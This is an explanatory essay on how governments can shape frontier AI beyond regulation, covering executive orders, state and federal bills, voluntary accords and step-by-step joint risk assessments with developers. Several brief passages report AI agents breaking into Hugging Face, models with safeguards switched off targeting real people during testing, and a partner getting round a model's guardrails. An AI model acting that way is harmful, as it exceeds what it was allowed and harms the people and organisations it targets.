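# Beyond traditional regulation: how governments can shape frontier AI and assess its risks with industry

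## What can a government do about AI besides writing rules?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model is a single program that can write prose, produce software, analyse documents and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer by itself. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for abilities "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge", so a model that counts as frontier one year may be ordinary the next.

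Few companies build such models, mainly because of the cost. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost 3.5-fold a year. The largest AI data centres now approach a gigawatt of power capacity, roughly enough for a million American homes. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data to chart the cost of the most expensive training run to date, which rose from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026, about ten times the cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Growth of 3.5-fold a year since early 2023 would have produced a more than sixtyfold increase, and Poleg warns that the estimates are very uncertain. On either figure, only companies that can raise enormous sums can compete. The American companies include Anthropic, OpenAI,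 Google, Meta and xAI.

Because so few companies develop frontier AI, officials can negotiate in person with the six chief executives, which they could never do with every restaurant owner in a country. That may not last. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations by 2026 and over 200 by 2030, though most of the 200 would probably be some way behind the frontier by then.

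### How ordinary regulation works

Traditional regulation consists of binding duties that a statute or an agency rule creates and the state enforces with penalties. A legislature passes a statute that sets a broad duty and gives an agency power over some activity. The agency then writes a rule that specifies which companies are covered, what tests they must run, what records they must keep, and by when. Companies comply and keep paperwork to prove it. Inspectors check the paperwork and sometimes the premises. If they find a breach, the agency can fine the company, order it to stop, or take it to court. Licensing is the strictest version, because the company may not start until the agency approves.

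The executive order on frontier AI that Donald Trump signed in June 2026 did not create a licence. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that it could not lawfully have done so without authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* likewise treats licensing of AI chips, training and the spread of models as requiring substantial new legislation, which may be months or years away.

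Rules of this kind apply before harm occurs, while liability applies afterwards. If a product injures someone, the victim can sue, and a court decides whether the company took reasonable care, roughly the care a sensible firm in its position would have taken. A regulator has to work out in advance which dangers matter and how to prevent them, while a judge has to understand only the accident in front of the court. But a lawsuit requires a victim, a culprit the victim can identify, and a company with enough money to pay, and the worst AI accidents people worry about could cost more than any company owns. Legislators sometimes connect the two systems with a safe harbour, which is legal protection for a company that meets a stated standard.

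### The other instruments

One alternative to writing rules is joint risk assessment, in which a government body and a developer test or analyse a model's dangers together, each supplying something the other lacks. Governments have built new institutions to do this. Most of the work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. It usually depends on pre-release access, which a developer gives to an outside assessor before the model goes on sale. Britain's testing body is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. The American one, a centre in the Commerce Department, started as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025 and is now called CAISSI.

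| Instrument | What the government supplies | What it gets | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint risk assessment | Secret intelligence, specialist testers | Early knowledge of what a model can do | No penalty; the company loses goodwill and access to officials |
| Negotiated commitments | A forum, public credit, sometimes a promise to hold off on rules | Promises about testing and controls | Bad publicity |
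| Standards | Technical staff, a neutral meeting place | An agreed description of good practice | No penalty, but a court may hold it against the company later |
| Outside audit | A demand for audits, criteria for auditors | Checks that need few inspectors of its own | Depends on whether a law or a customer requires the audit |
| Insurance and liability | Courts and the rules they apply | A price on risk, compensation for victims | No company can opt out of being sued; without insurance it pays the damages itself |
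| Purchasing | Money and a very large customer | Contract terms on safety and use | Lost contracts |
| Funding | Grants, computing time | Research that companies would not pay for | The company forgoes the money |
| Ownership | Capital | Votes, board seats, inside information | Its shares stay private unless a statute lets the state take them |
| Security help | Threat intelligence, experience of guarding secrets | Less chance that a rival state steals a model | The company defends itself alone |

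In most rows, a company that refuses loses only a benefit it might have wanted. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the talks on the American pre-release scheme, who said that the scheme relies on companies wanting the government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that." So the voluntary instruments work on companies that want something from the government, and hardly at all on developers abroad.

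The Congressional Research Service, which does analysis for the US Congress, notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a participating company may get closer help with security but may also face more probing questions about how it designed and trained its model.

### One model, nine instruments

An AI model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software can help defenders repair their own systems, but it can also help a criminal or a hostile state break into them. Anthropic trained such a model, Mythos, and in April 2026 gave it only to a small group of partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic widened the group from roughly 50 organisations to 200 on 2 June.

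On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary joint assessment for this sort of model. If a model's cyber abilities pass a classified threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, for instance to protect power grids or banks. The government knows things that no company does. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points to classified datasets and intelligence on who is attacking whom, which agencies could use to judge whether a model's cyber abilities are dangerous.

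Negotiated commitments would do less about a model like Mythos. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers monitoring of cyber risks and measures to stop models from hacking in unintended ways, but not whether to withhold a model that hacks well on request. A standard might help more if it specified how hard a model's safeguards must be to bypass, though CSET acknowledges that a required level of robustness may prove infeasible. An external auditor, which checks whether a company's safety controls work as claimed, could then test the safeguards against that standard. An insurer would want the auditor's report before setting a premium. A hospital that lost its records to an attacker could sue the developer if it could show which model the attacker had used.

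The government is also a customer for AI. Officials pressed for federal agencies to get Mythos so they could look for security holes in their own networks, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). This was awkward because the same administration had told agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, which developed Mythos. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports that the company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk".

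A government could fund defenders, and the order has agencies look for grant money for research on AI that detects vulnerabilities. If the state owned part of the developer, its representative on the board would hear about the model early and could vote on its release. The government could also help protect the model from theft, since a thief who copies its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can use it without any safeguards.

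Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a binding power instead. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra guardrails for the public. According to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, cited existing export-control laws and gave no reason. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. A trusted partner, which Gold (2026) identifies as Amazon in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, had found a way round Fable 5's guardrails. Anthropic answered that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

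Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that in return Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and to tell the government about malicious use of its models, and that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement. That right works as a legal backstop, a binding duty or penalty that applies if voluntary cooperation fails. It was a rough one because, without a published test for what counts as unsafe, a developer can't know beforehand what would lead Commerce to use it. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports the company's view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

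### Three meanings of "beyond regulation"

People who want governments to look beyond regulation can mean very different things. Some want other instruments to replace rules entirely, without binding duties later. Trump took roughly this position on the Accord. He called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

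Other proposals cover what governments can do before they write rules. CSET argues that comprehensive legislation may be years away, but that agencies can already use their existing powers to share intelligence and develop best practices, and that this work will show which future requirements are practical. It would also give courts a standard for judging reasonable care. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* starts from the premise that the institutions needed to govern very powerful AI take years to build, so governments that wait for the technology to arrive will be late. The Accord's text also leans toward this view, since it allows that putting the measures into law may eventually make sense.

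The third meaning of "beyond" is "in addition to", where a statute sets minimum requirements and other instruments add to them. Among the five proposals that Narayanan and colleagues compare, the 2023 "Zero Trust" plan from the AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups comes close to this. Developers must prove that they comply with binding requirements, and independent auditors with full access to the developers' data and systems keep checking after release. OpenAI's proposal from the same year gives most of the work to OpenAI's own teams and some invited outside testers.

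A government could use the same audit instead of rules, on top of them or before them, so it isn't enough to ask whether someone favours audits. Using audits instead of rules depends on companies keeping their promises when that becomes expensive. Using them on top of rules requires a legislature to act, which may be the hardest thing to get. If audits come before rules, the rules may never be written, partly because an agency that needs a company's permission to see its models has a reason not to annoy it. Taken far enough, this becomes regulatory capture, in which an overseer serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (2024) worried chiefly that capture would produce weak regulation or none, and 15 of them named agenda-setting as a channel for industry influence.

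It can be hard to tell what a government means by "voluntary". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary in name only. Outsiders have had trouble judging that claim because the administration had not released the framework as of 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*.

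### What business and civil society can do

Groups other than governments could also put pressure on AI developers. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a June study from the research organisation RAND, starts from the view that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of very powerful AI in time, because private firms do the research and the technology advances faster than policy. The researchers reviewed a selection of the literature, interviewed practitioners in business and civil society, and watched five tabletop exercises designed by RAND, in which players talk through how they would respond to a staged crisis. RAND's games on advanced AI typically involve ten to 16 people and last two hours.

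From this they drew three roles. The first is managing technical and operational risk, which is the job of the companies that build and use AI. Frontier developers, cloud providers and high-risk users could keep a separate risk function, give staff a formal way to raise alarms, and write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Smaller users could start by putting a named executive in charge, listing their uses of AI, sorting them roughly by risk, and making sure a human can override the system where the stakes are high. The second role is shaping incentives. Big buyers, investors, insurers and industry consortia could make safety a condition of contracts, funding or insurance. The third role is helping people through the disruption. Employers, unions, charities and professional bodies would provide retraining and credible information about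 AI.

Every action on the list is meant to be feasible under current law, so the programme is mainly for the period before rules exist, though it also fills gaps where rules never come. The evidence shows what informed people think they could do, but not that doing it lowers the risk, and the paper describes its findings as early.

An earlier RAND study had similar results and similar limits. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts to rate 11 categories of measures over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts rated incentives to find and disclose risks highest, along with voluntary safety standards. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may act lowest. But they were not very hopeful about any of the measures, and they rated feasibility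 as well as desirability, so a low score for mandatory audits may mean only that they did not expect Congress to pass them. They also gave their answers more than a year before the events of June 2026.

The sharpest criticism of RAND's June study comes from *Beyond Regulation*, a reply from the Institute for Sustainable Development, which compares the study's reliance on AI users and voluntary governance to giving car buyers a blueprint for making their own seatbelts. The reply calls for the makers of the models to be liable, and for chip designers and cloud companies to deny computing power to developers who ignore agreed safety standards. The seatbelt comparison is a little unfair, since the study gives frontier developers the heaviest duties, but it does fit smaller firms, which can keep a list of their AI tools but can't repair a model that somebody else trained. The reply's remedies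 face the same difficulty as RAND's, because the coalition of chip and cloud companies would also be voluntary, and clear liability for the makers would have to come from a legislature or a court.

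## Is ordinary rulemaking too slow or too blunt for frontier AI?

The most common complaint about rules for frontier AI is that they come too late, and the usual example is the EU AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, more than five years later.

### Can rules keep up?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

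Progress was slower when the Commission started work. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the length of the longest tasks models could do had doubled about every 196 days over its whole record and every 131 days since 2023. Even at the 196-day rate, that length would have grown roughly 900-fold between the proposal and the start of enforcement.

That number warrants some caution. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. Models do worse when judging success requires judgement. METR also had models design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

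Work inside the companies is messier too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. By that measure, the time horizon for real research at OpenAI is about three hours, or a little less. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes such figures as proof that forecasts based on METR's chart far exceed actual progress. But AI improves fastest at tasks that are easy to score, and breaking into a computer is one of them, so a regulator worried about hacking should probably watch METR's number.

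The five years are also misleading. The Commission's 2021 draft contained nothing specific on general-purpose models because hardly anyone in Brussels was thinking about them. Legislators added those rules after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, agreed on them in December 2023, and made developers' duties start in August 2025. They also chose to allow a one-year grace period before enforcement. The duties began less than three years after ChatGPT's release, which is still slow.

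China went much faster. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023. It issued the final version with six other agencies in July, and the measures took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft. The agencies made substantive changes to the draft, such as exempting companies that develop the technology without offering it to the public. They could move quickly because they used powers from existing statutes and needed no vote in a legislature. Their job was also easier because the measures deal mainly with what public chatbots produce, such as politically forbidden content, and much less with the dangers of the most capable models.

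Elected legislatures can be quick too. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The Commerce Department needed only days to cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026, because Congress had passed the export-control laws long before. Much of the delay therefore comes from getting legal authority, which a legislature could grant in advance.

Rapid AI progress is also a bigger problem for some rules than others. A list of required tests goes out of date as models improve, but a duty to test a model before release and report accidents doesn't. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would give officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and developers a year to publish the plans. If METR's trend continued, time horizons would triple by the first deadline and grow tenfold by the second.

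### What the state doesn't know

Regulators have to know what the danger is before they can write a rule, and developers hold most of that knowledge. In October 2026, Anthropic let METR look inside the company to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Officials drafting a rule from outside the company would know less than METR did, and the public knows even less than those officials.

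This is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules today, but a poor one against binding law in general. METR accepted the redactions because its access depended on Anthropic's consent. A statute can require a company to show an agency everything and require the agency to keep it secret. OpenAI itself wants the law to make labs track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI development.

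An agency that gets the data also needs people who can interpret it. Government pay and slow hiring make it harder to recruit them. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for every frontier developer, told the AP that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful. But Ball (2025), who is generally sceptical of government regulators, does not count hiring among their special weaknesses in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, because by most accounts the British and American testing bodies had recruited able people.

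Ball worries more about money and tools. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that has enforced export controls on AI chips since October 2022. Both parties support the controls, yet Congress has not funded the agency properly, and it works with outdated computer systems. He also expects agencies to be slow to adopt AI, though they would need it to supervise AI companies. A joint risk assessment needs the same staff and equipment, so an underfunded government would do it badly too.

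### Writing a rule for an unknown risk

Legislators who want to cover only the most dangerous models have mostly identified them by the computing power used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ball points out that such thresholds catch more and more ordinary models as the frontier advances. He adds that many thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which got much of their ability from extra training after the main run. He would regulate the company instead of the model, because developers update their models almost weekly.

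Legislators have taken some of this into account. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets its computing cutoff at 10^26 operations but counts later training as well, and it puts its heaviest duties on "very large" developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. That keeps small firms out as computing gets cheaper, but it would also leave a gap if someone found a way to train a dangerous model cheaply, and Congress would have to pass another law to close it.

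The alternative is to describe the danger. A bill that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced in July would cover any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public safety, or that someone could modify to do so (U.S. Senate, 2026). This wording won't go out of date, but a developer can't tell from it whether a given model counts. The same trade-off applies to what the company must do. The FRONTIER Act calls for enough risk reduction that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in one incident. The principle is sensible, but nobody can yet calculate the probability of such an incident with any confidence.

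### Competition with China

Mike Johnson, the Republican House Speaker, said in September that if Congress moved to "hyper-regulate" AI, "we'll lose the race to China", according to *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* in The New Indian Express. American rules bind companies that operate in America, so if those rules slow the companies down, Chinese developers gain ground without becoming any safer.

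How much a rule slows a company depends on the rule. The argument that regulation would make America fall behind China often assumes that China leaves its developers alone, but China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats without harming America's ability to stay ahead.

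### Ball's case against a central regulator

Ball's paper goes further than these practical complaints. He wrote it in April 2025, when he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. He draws on public choice economics, which studies how officials, lobbyists and politicians respond to their own incentives, and asks what a regulator is likely to do rather than what its founders intend.

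Capture by AI companies is one likely result, since officials who know less than the firms tend to defer to them. Ball thinks other lobbies are a bigger problem. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and the media, and some of these groups are among the most powerful lobbies in America. A single agency with power over a general-purpose technology would give them all one place to push for restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball says that elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly, and that a technical agency would let them avoid doing so.

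Ball also argues that AI companies need to share safety information but fear antitrust cases if they share it with each other, and fear that a regulator would use it against them. He asks why a society that distrusts monopolies gives the state a monopoly on regulation. He proposes instead that government license competing private bodies, which developers could choose to join in return for protection from some lawsuits.

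The lobbying argument is the most original part, and it applies best to an agency with broad powers. A body that deals only with catastrophic risks, as most of the 2026 bills propose, gives a teachers' union very little to lobby for, though it could still grow, as agencies often do. The funding argument is weaker than it looks, because Ball's private bodies would need a government agency to license and oversee them, and Congress could underfund that agency too.

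### Laws that leave the detail to others

Legislators have partly got round these problems by putting a general duty in the statute and letting someone else work out the details. The EU did this with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about a thousand participants, including AI companies, academics and campaign groups. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and developers who sign it promise to write a safety framework, assess the risks before release and report serious incidents.

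Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission then mainly checks whether the company follows the code. Signing doesn't give immunity. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, but it must find its own way to prove that it meets them and can expect more questions from the Commission.

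Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict a model's sale and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California left even more to the companies. Under SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who raise safety concerns. The state attorney general enforces it and can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

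New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's model but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

These laws answer the pace argument fairly well, because a company can revise its framework when the technology changes without waiting for a legislature. But a company can also revise it to promise less. SB 53 requires the company to publish its reasons, but the state can't reject the new version. Laws of this kind make companies keep their commitments, but rely on them to make commitments worth enforcing.

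### What the companies asked for

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, calls for Congress to build on the state laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". A national law would adopt what SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois act, SB 315, have in common, including published frameworks, incident reports, security for model weights and whistleblower protection. It would add yearly outside audits, and companies that failed to comply would face enforceable penalties. In return, the federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

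OpenAI also proposes compulsory testing by CAISI, the federal testing centre, for the most capable models before public release. Congress would first have to fund the centre, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and give it access to classified computers. CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, even for lack of staff, the company could release the model without penalty.

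This is a bigger concession than the voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409, and it would give officials the information they lack. It also gives a company that dislikes the results a fairly easy way out. Under the deadline rule, Congress could weaken the testing just by underfunding CAISI, the failure Ball describes at the export-control agency. The incident-reporting duty covers deployed models, so an accident with a model still in testing might fall outside it.

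Other companies want less. ArcaMax reported that Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft of the House bill and said its data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took the blueprint to Capitol Hill the day after its release and met Johnson, Schumer and other members of Congress, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. But populist Republicans such as Josh Hawley were unwilling to give AI firms a win, and many Democrats wanted to wait until after the midterm elections.

 

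### The deadlock of September 2026

The politics changed over the summer. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Altman and Elon Musk agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

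Thune was already negotiating a bill with fellow senators Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft, which they had not published, would create a duty of care requiring developers to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic harm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof of those precautions and send government auditors to test products, but could not define "reasonable". Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) adds that the government could stop the release of certain models and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

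| Proposal (2026) | Who would check the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI before release; certified private assessors at intervals | Recommend changes, but not block a release |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Suspend or restrict development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Warner's first bill, July | The National Security Agency, at least 21 days before release | Fine a company at least $100,000 a day |
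| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft, September | Commerce Department auditors | Demand proof of reasonable care; block some releases, subject to the courts |
| Warner's second bill, September | A new AI Safety Board, at least 45 days before release | Set enforceable technical standards |

The details of Warner's first bill come from PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. His second bill would have required, besides the 45 days' access, safety plans and incident reports within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incidents threatened national security. On 29 September he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, and Cruz objected. The same morning, Everett and Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the three-way negotiations were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the election. By evening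 Trump and the company chiefs had signed the Accord.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives both sides' reasons. Warner said he had pared the bill down as far as he could, and that mistakes on safety could make the other AI questions irrelevant. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Trump, asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, said, "Because they're outstanding people." Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted a role for independent judges. He also said any federal standard must deal with the patchwork of state laws, and that Congress shouldn't legislate in haste.

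Cruz's point about judges has some merit. One official issued the June order against Anthropic without publishing reasons, and an independent check would have helped. The order also makes Trump's position harder to defend. He said existing powers were enough to deal with the companies, but the power his administration used in June was designed to control exports, not to judge whether a model is safe. Cruz and Warner were closer than the vote suggests, since both were working on bills with binding duties for developers. They disagreed about who should run the tests, who could stop a release, and whether states should keep their laws.

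### What the new Congress could change

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, so they will decide which bills get hearings and votes. A spokeswoman for Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer promised comprehensive legislation, and Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a special committee on AI, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Senator Ted Cruz called the committee a bad idea but hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk.

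AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading proposals as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, compulsory incident reports and transparency rules. Some members of Congress also want to require a "kill switch" that lets a company shut down its own system. Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Lawmakers still haven't agreed on whether a federal law should override state laws, which is the provision companies most want.

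Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), and Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Some Republicans might vote for new rules. Josh Hawley of Missouri wants compulsory testing before release and has a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, for a federal evaluation programme. But even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its first month and Trump signed it, developers wouldn't have to publish their safety plans until early 2028.

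## How does a joint risk assessment work, step by step?

No federal law in the United States makes a developer hand over an unreleased model for testing, so officials usually have to ask for access. Developers have reasons to agree. For example, Anthropic can't tell by itself whether its chatbot gives away nuclear weapons secrets, because the law keeps those secrets from nearly all its staff. The agency that guards the secrets doesn't build chatbots. In a joint risk assessment, the two sides agree which harm to look for, sign terms on access and secrecy, build a test, run it, compare the result with a threshold, report the findings, and decide what to do about release.

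### From choosing a harm to releasing a model

A joint assessment starts with a particular harm, because nobody can measure whether a model is "dangerous" in general. CAISSI, the American testing centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), concentrates on what it calls demonstrable risks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Developers keep similar lists. According to CSET, OpenAI's covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. Only the government has secret intelligence on which weapons hostile groups are trying to make and where they get stuck, while only the developer knows which abilities improved sharply during its latest training run.

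The parties then agree on terms. The developer is lending out a very expensive product, so it wants to know who will use it, on which computers, and what they may copy or publish. The agency decides which of the developer's staff, if any, can see its questions, and only it can grant security clearances. The developer controls access to the model, which can range from the version customers get to one without safeguards, or even to the model's internal workings. The parties also have to decide when to test. An early version may be much weaker than the finished model, but a test in the last week before launch leaves no time to fix anything. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own body, suggests that developers bring in outsiders when the tests are likely to be most informative, which leaves the choice with the developers.

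To build the test, someone has to turn the harm into tasks with answers that a tester can check. For hacking, that might be a practice network to break into. For weapons, it might be questions a specialist would ask a new recruit, some of which have secret answers. CSET wants CAISI, as the American centre was called until recently, and the Energy Department's laboratories to continue their work on tests that use classified data on chemical and biological risks. That work builds on a 2024 agreement between the Commerce and Energy departments. Company engineers can help because they know how to get the best performance out of the model, and a model that testers have set up badly looks safer than it is. Outsiders can also check how the developer ran its own tests instead of writing new ones, which is cheaper but can miss a danger the developer never thought of.

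Testers usually need to test a model both with and without its safeguards. Tests without safeguards measure what someone could do with the model after stealing it or getting round its refusals, while tests with safeguards measure how hard those refusals are to get round. Customers can't buy a version without safeguards, so testers depend on the developer to provide one. Testing without safeguards can itself cause harm. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 UK AISI, the British testing body, turned off key cyber safeguards on models from Anthropic and OpenAI and gave them internet access, and the models targeted real people and organisations. American agencies have since published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, including confirming that AI agents are contained before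 they resume work and notifying the government (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

A score means little until it is compared with a threshold. Developers set their own thresholds in their safety frameworks, such as a model giving substantial help to someone making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer whose model crosses a threshold usually has to add protections and then assess whether they work. The government can contribute its assessment of how much help a given adversary already has, because a model that tells terrorists what they already know adds little risk. CSET notes that a company may feel pressure to release a model that crosses its threshold if a competitor, perhaps a Chinese one, is about to release something similar. It wants CAISI to become the authoritative source on which risks are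 intolerable. That would help, but companies would face no penalty for ignoring the guidance, and the competitive pressure would remain.

The testers then report to the developer, and often to other agencies. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes the usual process as a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before the company decides whether to release the model. Only the company's engineers can make the fixes. The public may hear very little about the results. CSET accepts that officials might want to stay vague for a while about what the newest models can do, so that they have time to prepare, but it warns that too much secrecy would breed mistrust abroad. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the Trump administration reportedly told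 CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments, though the centre's website still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month.

The developer decides whether to release the model as is, make it refuse certain requests, restrict it to chosen customers, or wait. The government's testers can only advise. The government has stronger powers outside the assessment, as the Commerce Department showed in June when it used export controls against Anthropic.

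### The nuclear-risk partnership

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began assessing Anthropic's models in April 2024. For a year, its staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment, acting as adversaries and trying to get dangerous help from the model.

Next, according to Anthropic, the NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let it share it with the company. Anthropic's engineers then turned the list into a classifier, a separate AI system that reads conversations and labels them, much as a spam filter does with email.

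The NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of these, some worrying and some harmless, from example prompts that the NNSA supplied. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

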